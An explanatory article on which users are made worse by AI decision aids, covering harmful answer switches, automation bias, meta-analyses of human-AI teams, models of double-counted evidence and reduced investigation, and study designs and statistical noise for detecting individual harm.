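# Which users are made worse by AI assistance, and why

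## What does it mean for AI assistance to make someone worse?

Many people now make decisions with help from AI. A radiologist sees a box around a suspected fracture, a lawyer reads a machine-written analysis of a case, and a forecaster gets a suggested probability. To test such an aid, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without it, and they usually report the average difference, which is mostly a gain. But an aid that improves the average can still make a particular doctor's or analyst's decisions worse.

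A junior doctor in a children's emergency department might correctly record that an X-ray of a foot shows no fracture, then change her answer to "fracture" because detection software has drawn a box around a growth zone on the bone behind the little toe, which can look like a break in a child. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (Ziegner, Pape and colleagues, 2025) counted changes of this kind and found that this growth zone was the software's most common site of false alarms. Three residents (doctors still in specialist training) at a Leipzig hospital each read 1,672 X-ray examinations, giving one diagnosis before seeing the software's output and another afterward. In 4.1% of readings, the second diagnosis corrected an error. In 1.5%, or about 75 of roughly 5,000 readings, the resident replaced a correct diagnosis with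 a wrong one.

### Switches and reliance

Unassisted performance is how well a person does the task without the AI, and assisted performance is how well the same person does it with the AI. The effect of assistance is assisted minus unassisted performance, for one person or for a group, so a negative value means harm. A harmed user is someone whose true average performance over many cases is lower with the AI than without it. A harmful switch occurs when a person changes a correct answer to a wrong one because of the AI's advice, and a helpful switch is the reverse.

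When every answer is simply right or wrong, and people change their answers only because of the advice, these terms fit together in one line of arithmetic. Cases that stay right or stay wrong cancel out, which leaves:

effect on accuracy = share of helpful switches − share of harmful switches

For the Leipzig residents, that is a gain of 2.6 percentage points (4.1 − 1.5), from 87.5% to 90.1% correct. Some of the three residents' decisions got worse, but on these figures none of them was a harmed user, because each found more of the fractures with the software and none raised more false alarms.

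The balance between helpful and harmful switches varies a good deal between studies. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists working with the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 128 of 500 diagnoses, improving 104 and worsening 24. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, doctors with a model's help corrected 435 of 1,680 diagnoses and never switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, so harmful switches are not inevitable.

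One common explanation for harmful switches is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it conflicts with one's own evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) uses harmful switches to measure automation bias and found a rate of about 7% among pathology experts. This measure is convenient but imprecise, because a person can check the advice carefully and still switch to a wrong answer. Automation bias can also cause harm without a switch, when a user overlooks something because the system did not flag it.

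Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Frequent agreement with the AI does not prove appropriate reliance. As Raees and Papangelis point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a user who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results without telling good advice from bad. Researchers can infer reliance only when the person and the AI start with different answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these cases into four outcomes: the person keeps a right answer despite wrong advice, gives up a right answer for wrong advice, gives up a wrong answer for right advice, or keeps a wrong answer despite right advice.

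Over-reliance is also not the same as harm. Say a user always defers to the AI, and in every 100 cases there are 20 where she is wrong and the AI is right, and 5 where she is right and the AI is wrong. Deferring then raises her accuracy by 15 percentage points. If those two numbers were reversed, it would lower her accuracy by 15 points.

### Four claims about "worse"

The claim that AI made people worse may mean that the AI made one decision worse, that a person does worse on average, that a group does worse on average, or that people with the AI do worse than the AI alone. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

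Showing that AI made a particular decision worse requires knowing what the person would have decided without it, which is rarely possible outside an experiment. *A European artificial intelligence sovereignty agenda for healthcare* describes an elderly patient with a painful shoulder after a fall. An AI system flagged a fracture of the upper arm, and the radiologist confirmed it but did not report that the shoulder was also dislocated. Doctors discovered the dislocation two weeks later, and the patient was left with a torn rotator cuff and severely limited movement. The AI's finding may well have led the radiologist to stop looking too early, but radiologists also miss dislocations without AI, so the case doesn't show whether AI caused this error.

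Making the same mistake as the AI is also weak evidence that the AI made someone worse, because hard cases can mislead both. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In the comparison condition, the AI ran in the background where doctors could not see it, and they still matched its wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The difference could be due to over-reliance, but it was not statistically significant.

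Even a change from right to wrong may have nothing to do with the advice. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 eardrum images, then diagnose them again three months later with AI predictions. Across 1,300 pairs of readings, 384 wrong answers became right and 46 right answers became wrong. In 33 of those 46, the AI's prediction had been the clinician's own original, correct answer. Following the AI would have kept them right, so the change was probably ordinary inconsistency between one reading and the next. That leaves 13 candidates for a harmful switch. (The 384 deserve some suspicion too, since the assisted reading always came second and the clinicians may have learned something in between.)

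Showing that AI makes a person worse on average requires many cases from that person, with and without the AI, and a statistical way to tell a real decline from bad luck. The cases must include ones where the AI was right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, students reading X-rays lost 9.6 percentage points of accuracy on images where the AI was wrong, but gained 13.0 points where it was right and 4.4 points overall. The loss shows that wrong advice can mislead students, but it isn't enough to call them a harmed group. However, the same students lost 3.4 points on images that contained disease, so a group can improve on a whole task while getting worse at the part that matters most.

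Unlike the other meanings of "worse", doing worse than the AI alone is not harm caused by assistance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 working alone 92%. The physicians with access missed a large possible gain, but there was no sign in the trial that the model made them worse as a group. Someone can also do better than the AI alone and still be made worse by using it, for example by scoring 81% unaided but 78% with an AI that scores 73%.

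### How an average hides harmed users

The figures below are invented. They represent true long-run averages for ten people who use the same AI, with switches counted per 100 cases.

| User | Unassisted accuracy (%) | Helpful switches | Harmful switches | Assisted accuracy (%) | Effect of assistance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 15 | 2 | 71 | +13 |
| B | 62 | 14 | 2 | 74 | +12 |
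| C | 65 | 5 | 9 | 61 | −4 |
| D | 68 | 12 | 3 | 77 | +9 |
| E | 70 | 10 | 2 | 78 | +8 |
| F | 73 | 9 | 2 | 80 | +7 |
| G | 75 | 3 | 9 | 69 | −6 |
| H | 78 | 7 | 2 | 83 | +5 |
| I | 82 | 5 | 2 | 85 | +3 |
| J | 86 | 2 | 9 | 79 | −7 |
| Average | 71.7 | 8.2 | 4.2 | 75.7 | +4.0 |

A trial of this AI would show an average gain of four points. All ten users make some harmful switches, but only C, G and J are harmed users. If those three were the night staff, the night staff would be a harmed group, with an average loss of nearly six points. If the AI alone is 84% accurate, nine of the ten users do worse with it than it does by itself, even though it helps six of those nine.

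### Measures of performance

Accuracy, the share of cases a person gets right, is the simplest measure and sometimes a misleading one, because it counts every error alike. Medical studies therefore split it in two. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the reader correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader correctly clears:

sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

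specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives)

The split between sensitivity and specificity matters most when a condition is rare. If 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer, a reader with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity gets 895 right. With an AI, her sensitivity falls to 70% and her specificity rises to 94%, so she gets 928 right. Her accuracy rises by more than three points, but she misses 15 cancers instead of 10.

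Rare errors can matter even when sensitivity improves. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists read 115 throat biopsies with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. With AI, average sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 83% to 89%. But in five assisted readings, a pathologist agreed with the AI and missed a cancer they had recognised without it. Some of these misses may reflect the kind of inconsistency Yi and colleagues found, though here the AI's prediction was wrong each time.

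When the answer to a task is a quantity, researchers measure its distance from the true value. This can give a different result from counting right and wrong answers, so a claim that AI made someone worse has to specify the measure. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and later with an AI. With the AI, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average. But the researchers also scored each estimate by whether it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one type of DNA test, and in about 7% of the assisted readings the expert switched from the correct side to the wrong one. The two measures can differ even for a single answer. If a sample contains 30% tumour cells, an expert who moves from 45% to 24% gets closer to the truth but lands on the wrong side of the threshold.

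Forecasters, and some doctors, give probabilities, and their error is usually measured with the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all cases, so lower scores are better. A doctor who gives 90% to a diagnosis that turns out to be correct has an error of 0.01. If she lowers her estimate to 60% because an AI raised doubts, she still favours the right diagnosis and has made no harmful switch, but her error is now 0.16.

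### The average picture

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard reference for average effects. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many experiments, and covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments dated January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. The researchers put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

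People with AI did clearly better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but somewhat worse than whichever was better in each experiment, the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second number is an average shortfall against the best available performer, which is the fourth claim above. It does not mean that AI makes people worse, though it is easily reported that way. In one of the experiments, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Working with the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points but left them four points below the AI alone. On a bird-identification task with the same design, people alone scored 81%, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%.

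The hotel and bird results fit the general pattern. Human-AI combinations did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54), but better than either alone when the human was stronger (g = 0.46). They also did worse than the better party on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27). They did better on tasks that involved creating open-ended content, but that gain (g = 0.19) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

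There are reasons to be cautious about these averages. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing a gain over the unaided human were more likely to be published, so 0.64 may be too high. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), they found no overall gain or loss compared with the better of the human or the AI alone when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Most participants also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis had conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. Results tended to be better in those conditions, especially where the AI also explained its output. No experiment deliberately varied the feedback, so something else about those studies could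 explain the better results.

In October 2026 the same team published a successor limited to generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search the literature, select studies and extract the numbers, and pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. The results were close to the earlier ones. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of human and AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experiments measured the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Smaller experiments again reported larger gains over the unaided human. The new analysis also hints that harm is more likely when the human is stronger than the AI, since people with AI beat people alone by a wide margin only when the AI was the stronger of the two.

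Both meta-analyses pool the averages of experimental conditions, and the large variation they report is between experiments, not between people. An experiment on the ten users in the table above would count as a gain of four points in either meta-analysis.

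## How can extra information lead to worse decisions?

In theory, advice should never make an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average, because she can always ignore it and decide as she would have without it. Bad advice can still mislead her in a single case. Decision theorists define the value of information as the improvement it brings when someone makes the best possible use of it, so the value can be zero but not negative.

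Users whose decisions get worse with AI assistance either use the advice poorly or want something other than the best possible decision, such as a decent decision that takes less work.

### Counting the switches

Take a task with a yes-or-no answer. Let p be the user's unassisted accuracy and q the AI's accuracy, and suppose for now that their errors are independent, so that the AI does no worse on the cases the user gets wrong than on the others. When the two agree, the user keeps her answer. When they disagree, one of them must be right. In a share (1 − p)q of all cases the user is wrong and the AI is right, and she switches in a fraction h of those. In a share p(1 − q) she is right and the AI is wrong, and she switches in a fraction f of those. Then:

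effect of assistance = (1 − p)qh − p(1 − q)f

This follows from an expression for assisted accuracy that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use to model advice-taking. Here h is the helpful-switch rate and f the harmful-switch rate. Both are shares of the opportunities to switch, not of all cases. Rearranging the formula shows that assistance harms the user when

f/h > [q ÷ (1 − q)] ÷ [p ÷ (1 − p)]

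The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being right divided by the user's odds. (Someone who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1.) Here are two invented users of the same AI, which is right 80% of the time:

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted accuracy (p) | 90% | 60% |
| Helpful-switch rate (h) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Harmful-switch rate (f) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Helpful switches per 100 cases | 3.2 | 19.2 |
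| Harmful switches per 100 cases | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Effect of assistance (points) | −2.2 | +13.2 |
| f/h | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Harm begins when f/h exceeds | 0.44 | 2.67 |

The novice accepts half of the bad advice she gets and still gains 13.2 points. The expert accepts bad advice less often, and slightly less often relative to how often she accepts good advice, yet she loses 2.2 points. She loses because she is seldom wrong, which gives the AI few chances to help. In 100 cases it can correct her 8 times, but it contradicts a right answer of hers 18 times. To break even without accepting more good advice, she would have to cut her harmful-switch rate (the share of those right answers she abandons) from 0.30 to below 0.18.

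If a user can't tell good advice from bad at all, f equals h and the formula simplifies to h(q − p). She then does worse with the AI whenever it is less accurate than she is, and the loss grows as she follows its advice more often.

Berger and colleagues estimated switching rates from ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfake videos. The AI contradicted a wrong human answer in 21% of cases, and people then switched 34% of the time. It contradicted a right answer in 13% of cases, and people then switched 20% of the time. That is about 7.1 helpful and 2.6 harmful switches per 100 cases, so the typical participant was far from being harmed and, if anything, ignored too much good advice.

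Berger and colleagues also found that strong and weak performers did not differ systematically in how well they told good advice from bad or how readily they took it. If everyone switches at roughly the same rates, the most skilled people have the most to lose. With the average rates above and the AI's average accuracy of 77%, the formula gives a break-even point at an unassisted accuracy of about 85%, though this is a rough guide and not a finding. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, even the top third of performers did better with advice than without it.

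The formula only adds up cases, so it can be wrong only if its assumptions are. It assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with them, but in the eardrum study by Yi and colleagues, most of the right answers that clinicians abandoned were ones the AI had agreed with. It also assumes that a user's h and f stay the same when the AI changes. If a user becomes warier as soon as the AI gets worse, rates measured with one system will not predict what happens with the next.

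### When the user and the AI make the same mistakes

Independence is the weakest assumption, because a blurred image or an unusual case can mislead both a person and a machine. Berger and colleagues' main proposal is to combine independent human and AI judgements instead of giving advice, with a second person to settle disagreements. The ten datasets give fairly direct evidence that people and AI find the same cases hard. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, was right only 47% of the time.

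Let b be the share of cases in which the user and the AI are both wrong. The AI can then correct the user in 1 − p − b of cases, and contradicts a right answer in 1 − q − b, so

effect of assistance = (1 − p − b)h − (1 − q − b)f

If errors are independent, b is (1 − p)(1 − q), which gives back the earlier formula. Each extra percentage point of shared errors changes the effect by f − h points, which is a loss for anyone who accepts good advice more readily than bad. With independent errors, the expert and the AI are both wrong in 2% of cases. If they are both wrong in 6% instead, and she switches at the same rates, her loss grows from 2.2 points to 2.6. If the AI is wrong every time she is, she is right whenever they disagree, so its advice can only hurt her.

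In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) call cases where only the AI is right "exploitable" and cases where only the human is right "dangerous". Exploitable cases outnumber dangerous ones only if the AI is more accurate than the human, regardless of how much their errors overlap.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The switching formula takes h and f as given, so it doesn't explain why a sensible person would give up so many right answers. One explanation is that people don't notice how much of the AI's evidence they already have.

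In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) split the benefit of assistance into two parts:

realised benefit = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it

The first part is how much an ideal reasoner who knows what the user knows would improve by also seeing the AI's output. This improvement can't be negative. The penalty is the average distance between that reasoner's decision and the user's actual decision. Assistance does harm when the penalty is larger than the improvement.

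How much new information an AI offers depends on the person receiving it, so the AI's benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI use different evidence, and each catches 70% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83%. But an AI that reads the same X-ray in the same way as an expert may score well by itself and give the expert almost no new information.

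Their equation is a mathematical identity for certain measures of error, including squared error, so no experiment could refute it. It does not apply directly to counts of right and wrong answers. It also compares the assisted user with someone who works alone and makes perfect use of her own information, which few people do.

To make predictions, Amin and colleagues have to specify how people misuse advice. They treat the available evidence as a set of separate cues, some seen by the human, some by the AI and some by both. The overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. They then assume correlation neglect, which means the person treats her own view and the AI's as independent and so counts the shared cues twice. The evidence they cite for this behavior includes an experiment with radiologists.

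A house valuation shows how double counting can do harm. Suppose a valuer estimates a price by averaging m comparable sales, and has a flat prior, meaning no opinion about the price before she looks at them. The AI averages n sales, k of which are also among hers, so the overlap is k/n. The sales are independent and equally good guides to the price, each with an average squared error of s, so her own estimate has a squared error of s/m. Precision is one divided by squared error, so here it is proportional to the number of sales.

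If she neglects the correlation, she averages all m + n sales as if they were different. The k shared sales get double weight, and the squared error becomes

s(m + n + 2k) ÷ (m + n)²

Assistance harms her if this is more than s/m. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves 2km > n(m + n), and dividing both sides by 2mn gives k/n > 1/2 + n/(2m). In words, harm occurs when

overlap > 1/2 + (AI precision) ÷ (2 × human precision)

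Suppose she has ten sales and the AI has four, three of which are also hers. The overlap is 0.75, above the threshold of 1/2 + 4/20 = 0.70, so she should do worse with the AI. Her squared error does rise slightly, from 0.100s to 20s/196, or 0.102s. An ideal reasoner would count each of the eleven different sales once and get 0.091s. The AI's one new sale could therefore have reduced her error by about 0.009s, but double counting the three shared sales added about 0.011s. If only two of the AI's four sales were also hers, her error would fall from 0.100s to 0.092s.

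That loss is small, and under these assumptions it could not be much bigger. In the worst case, the user already has all of the AI's evidence, which is a third as precise as her own, and her squared error rises by only one eighth. In the yes-or-no version of the model, someone who is right 80% of the time alone would still be right at least about 78.6% of the time with the AI. If a study finds a much larger loss, double counting can't fully explain it. The user may also be giving the AI's view more weight than its quality deserves.

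The harm condition has an odd feature, which is that a weaker AI makes harm more likely. A weak AI with high overlap adds little that is new but still gets counted as fresh evidence. As the AI improves, its new information eventually outweighs the double counting. Amin and colleagues work out who decides best at each level of overlap: the person alone, the person with the AI, or the AI alone. The table uses their example, in which the person's own evidence and her prior knowledge each have a precision of 1. (With prior knowledge in the model, human precision in the condition above becomes the sum of the two.)

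| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | AI precision below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | below 1.00 | never | above 1.00 |

When overlap is below one half, assistance always helps. Above one half, a weak AI does harm, but a stronger one may help. At the highest overlap in the table, the person does better alone than with any AI the model allows. The last column compares the assisted person with the AI rather than with the person working alone. An ideal reasoner would never do worse than the AI, because she could always adopt its answer.

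Amin and colleagues assume that the person judges the AI's precision correctly and errs only about the overlap. Kong and colleagues, from the same group at MIT, relax this assumption in a model of yes-or-no decisions by adding a trust parameter, the weight a person puts on the AI's evidence relative to the weight she should. At full trust, the condition for harm is the same as the flat-prior one above. At half trust, harm occurs only when overlap exceeds a threshold of at least 0.75. People who distrust the AI are therefore better protected from a weak and repetitive one, but they also benefit less from a strong one.

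Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with AI. The workers gave the AI only about 29% of the weight it deserved, and their estimated overlap with it was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. At that level of trust, Kong and colleagues' model predicts harm only when overlap is at least 0.86. The absence of harm fits the theory, but its prediction of harm at high overlap remains untested. Experts who study the same scans as an AI may well have far more overlap with it than these crowd workers had on exam questions.

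Some of the results count against parts of the theory. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect, but were too imprecise to show how far workers allowed for the overlap. The two language models also differed in overlap on the same questions, whereas Amin and colleagues had argued that overlap depends mainly on the field and stays roughly constant as AI improves, if AI systems draw cues at random from a fixed pool. Both papers also reduce the AI's message to a single number. When Kong and colleagues replaced the workers' choices with a rule that weighed only the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers with Llama. Being able to read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning seems to have helped the workers.

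A better test would vary how much of the AI's evidence people have already seen, while holding the AI's accuracy fixed. If correlation neglect causes harm, people should give the AI the same weight regardless of this overlap, and their decisions should get worse when a weak AI mostly repeats what they already know. If they properly discount repeated evidence, or do just as badly when the AI's evidence is all new, correlation neglect is the wrong explanation for that task.

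### Advice that stops people looking further

Extra information can lead to worse decisions even when the person receiving it reasons well. After seeing an AI's output, a doctor can usually order another test or read more of the patient's notes, and the advice affects whether she does. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model someone who reasons perfectly but finds investigating an effort. A doctor like this weighs the quality of her decision against the effort of reaching it, whereas her patient cares only about the quality of the decision.

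Their main example has three kinds of patient and one possible treatment. Severe cases are 10% of patients, and each gains 3 units from treatment. Low-risk patients are 30%, and each gains 1 unit. The other 60% have a condition that makes treatment dangerous, and each loses 3 units. Leaving a patient untreated yields 0. Without AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to investigate before deciding. Her decisions yield an average of 0.364 units per patient, and subtracting 0.244 for her effort leaves 0.120.

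Now the doctor gets an AI that identifies every severe case and never raises a false alarm. She treats everyone it flags, which yields 3 × 0.1 = 0.300 units per patient. Treatment would harm two thirds of the patients it does not flag and slightly help the other third. Investigating used to be worthwhile mainly because it might turn up a severe case. The AI now finds all of those, so investigating the remaining patients is no longer worth the effort, and she treats none of them. Her net result more than doubles, from 0.120 to 0.300, but the value of her decisions falls by 17.6%, even though she used an error-free AI perfectly by her own standards. The low-risk patients lose out, because she used to find and treat some of them.

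Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when there are only two states of the world, such as disease or no disease, whatever actions are available. Advice can then make one state seem more or less likely, but it can't shift attention from one distinction to another. With three states it can, as the example shows.

Advice can also redirect effort without stopping it. In another of their examples, someone sorts cases into three serious categories and a routine one, and getting a serious case right is worth six times as much as getting a routine one right. Without advice, she ignores the routine category and concentrates on telling the serious ones apart. When an AI indicates that a case is probably routine, she starts using that label too and puts less effort into distinguishing the serious categories. The value of her decisions drops by only about 0.6%.

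Improving the advice does not necessarily remove the harm. Chen and colleagues show that wherever harmful advice of this kind exists, the AI can be made steadily more informative, starting from no information, in a way that first makes decisions worse and then makes them better. An intermediate version may be good enough to discourage users from checking but not good enough to replace their checking.

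These results are theoretical, with numerical examples, and they assume that the decision-maker knows how reliable the AI is, updates her beliefs exactly, and chooses the best possible investigation given a cost that depends on how much uncertainty it removes. Real doctors do none of this precisely, and hospital rules may fix which tests they order. But the central claim doesn't depend on such precision and is easy to check. Researchers could record the tests, searches and second looks that people carry out with and without advice. If advice worsens decisions in this way, people should gather less information, or less of the kind that matters, and the loss should disappear when everyone has to complete the same checks. A loss that persists when the checks are held fixed must have another cause, as must a loss suffered by an ideal reasoner on a task with only two states.

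## How can a study tell which people were harmed?

Establishing that AI made someone's decisions worse is difficult because nobody can judge the same case for the first time both with and without it. A radiologist who diagnoses a scan alone already knows the scan when she gets the AI's output, and if she sees the output first, she can't forget it. Statisticians can observe what happened under one condition but not what would have happened under the other, which they call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Studies therefore compare different people, different cases or different occasions, and that choice determines what kind of harm they can detect.

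### Comparing study designs

The simplest design randomly assigns people to work with or without the AI. The difference in average scores estimates the AI's average effect on the whole group, or on any large enough subgroup. Since each person works under only one condition, the design can't show whether the AI harmed a particular person. A doctor who scores 70% with the AI might have scored 60% or 80% without it.

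In a crossover with different cases, each person handles some cases with the AI and others without it. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used this design for 107 of their 140 radiologists, who each read 30 chest X-ray cases per condition. Memory can't distort the comparison, because nobody sees a case twice. But a reader may get harder cases in one condition by chance, and random assignment evens this out only across many readers. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a similar design that randomizes for each case whether the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation.

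In the repeated-reading design, people judge the same cases in both conditions, with a gap in between. This cancels out the difficulty of the cases, but people may remember them. *Bringing light to the reading room*, a study of lighting, left more than six months between readings because earlier research had found that readers clearly recognised images they had seen a short time before. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends at least four weeks in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in scans. In the studies that *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reviewed, the gaps ranged from one week to six months.

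The order of the readings matters too. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists read every case without AI first and then with AI, on average 6.3 days later and sometimes on the same day. The correct diagnosis was among their top three in 75.4% of cases without AI and 78.3% with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and even a significant one could have come from seeing the cases twice. Randomising which reading comes first deals with this problem.

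When people read the same cases first without AI and then with it, some right answers become wrong, but many of these changes are ordinary inconsistency, as the eardrum study by Yi and colleagues showed. Researchers can measure that inconsistency by having people read some cases twice without AI. If 6% of answers go from right to wrong when the second reading includes AI, and 4% do when it doesn't, the AI accounts for roughly two of the six percentage points. This estimates how many decisions the AI made worse, but not which ones.

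Researchers can see the AI's effect on a single decision most closely by having people answer before they see its output, as the Leipzig residents did. A second look can change an answer by itself, but a switch to the AI's wrong answer is good evidence of harm. Because everyone has already completed a full unaided reading, this design can't detect harm that occurs when the AI discourages people from looking carefully, as in the model by Chen and colleagues. In the FDA guidance, this design is for software that doctors consult only after their own reading. The guidance recommends separate sessions for software that they use from the start.

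| Design | Harm to a group | Harm to a person | Harm on a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | Yes | No | No |
| Crossover with different cases | Yes | Yes, with many cases | No |
| Repeated reading of the same cases | Yes | Yes, usually with fewer cases | Only an estimate of how many |
| Answer first, then see the AI | Only harm from switching | Only harm from switching | Yes, with some doubt about each switch |
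| Good AI against bad AI | Not relative to no AI | Not relative to no AI | Not relative to no AI |

The last row covers experiments in which everyone gets advice and only its quality varies. Suppose people score 85% with an accurate AI and 70% with a faulty one. The faulty AI helps them if they would score 65% alone, but harms them if they would score 75%. The experiment shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but it can't show whether people do worse than they would with no AI. Measuring that requires some people to work without AI, or some cases to be handled without it. The FDA guidance recommends unaided reading as the usual comparison.

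### How noisy is one person's result?

Even a design that can show harm to a person needs a lot of cases. Let p₀ be someone's true unassisted accuracy, p₁ her true assisted accuracy, and n the number of cases she handles in each condition, all different. The difference between her two scores then has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of

√[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n]

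At 80% accuracy and 30 cases per condition, the standard error is √(0.16/30 + 0.16/30) = 0.103, or about 10 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many cases, so a standard error of 2.5 points takes 512 cases per condition. The last column of the table is for a user whose true accuracy rises from 80% to 84% with the AI's help.

| Cases per condition | Standard error (points) | Smallest statistically significant loss (points) | Chance that a user who truly gains 4 points scores lower with AI |
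|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.3 | 20 | 28% |
| 100 | 5.7 | 11 | 20% |
| 200 | 4.0 | 8 | 13% |
| 512 | 2.5 | 5 | 4% |

If 100 such users took the 30-case test, about 28 would score lower with the AI, and about 11 would score at least ten points lower, even though the AI harmed none of them. The standard error of their average effect would be only about one point, so the same study can measure the effect on a group precisely and still give almost no reliable information about its individual members.

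Drug researchers face the same problem. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* illustrates it with a simulated trial of 30 patients. Someone who looked only at the treated patients could rank them by improvement and label some "responders" and others "non-responders", even though outcomes in the placebo group also varied.

Having each person read the same cases with and without AI reduces the noise in the estimate of how AI affects that person. If the true effect is small, the standard error is about √(d/n), where n is the number of cases and d is the share that the person gets right on one reading and wrong on the other. At 80% accuracy, d would be 32% if the two readings were of unrelated cases. If d is 10% when the cases are the same, a standard error of 2.5 percentage points takes 160 cases, each read twice, instead of 512 different cases per condition.

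These formulas treat each case as an independent draw, which isn't quite true. Someone who reads all her unassisted cases on a good morning and all her assisted ones on a bad afternoon will look harmed, however many cases she reads. *Submitted for Your Consideration* makes this point about drug trials, where comparing one period on the drug with one on placebo cannot separate a patient's personal response from other variation. The remedy in *Response heterogeneity* is to give each participant both treatments more than once. AI studies can do this by mixing assisted and unassisted cases within each session or by alternating the two conditions over several sessions.

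### Regression to the mean

Noise can also create a convincing but false pattern in who is harmed. Suppose 1,000 users have a true accuracy that averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the AI affects none of them. Each user handles 30 cases without it and 30 with it. A researcher then splits the users into fifths by unassisted score and compares the groups. The table gives the average results over many simulated studies, using a bell-curve approximation.

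| Fifth of users, by unassisted score | Unassisted score (%) | Assisted score (%) | Apparent effect (points) | Score on 30 new unassisted cases (%) | Effect with split sampling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 67.7 | 76.0 | +8.3 | 76.0 | 0 |
| Second | 75.3 | 78.5 | +3.2 | 78.5 | 0 |
| Middle | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0 | 80.0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 84.7 | 81.5 | −3.2 | 81.5 | 0 |
| Highest | 92.3 | 84.0 | −8.3 | 84.0 | 0 |

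The lowest fifth on the unassisted test includes many average users who had bad luck, and the highest fifth includes many who had good luck. Their luck doesn't carry over to the assisted cases, so both groups' scores move back towards 80%. This makes the AI appear to help the weakest users by eight points and harm the strongest by eight.

Yu and colleagues derive the size of this error for a regression of the effect of assistance on unassisted error. Let T be the true variance in unassisted error between users, V the variance that chance adds, and C the covariance between users' true unassisted error and their true effect of assistance. The slope should be C/T, but the naive calculation gives

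(C + V) ÷ (T + V)

In the simulation, C is 0, T is 25 and V is about 52.5, so the naive slope is 0.68. Each extra point of unassisted error appears to add 0.68 points of benefit, but this increase is entirely spurious.

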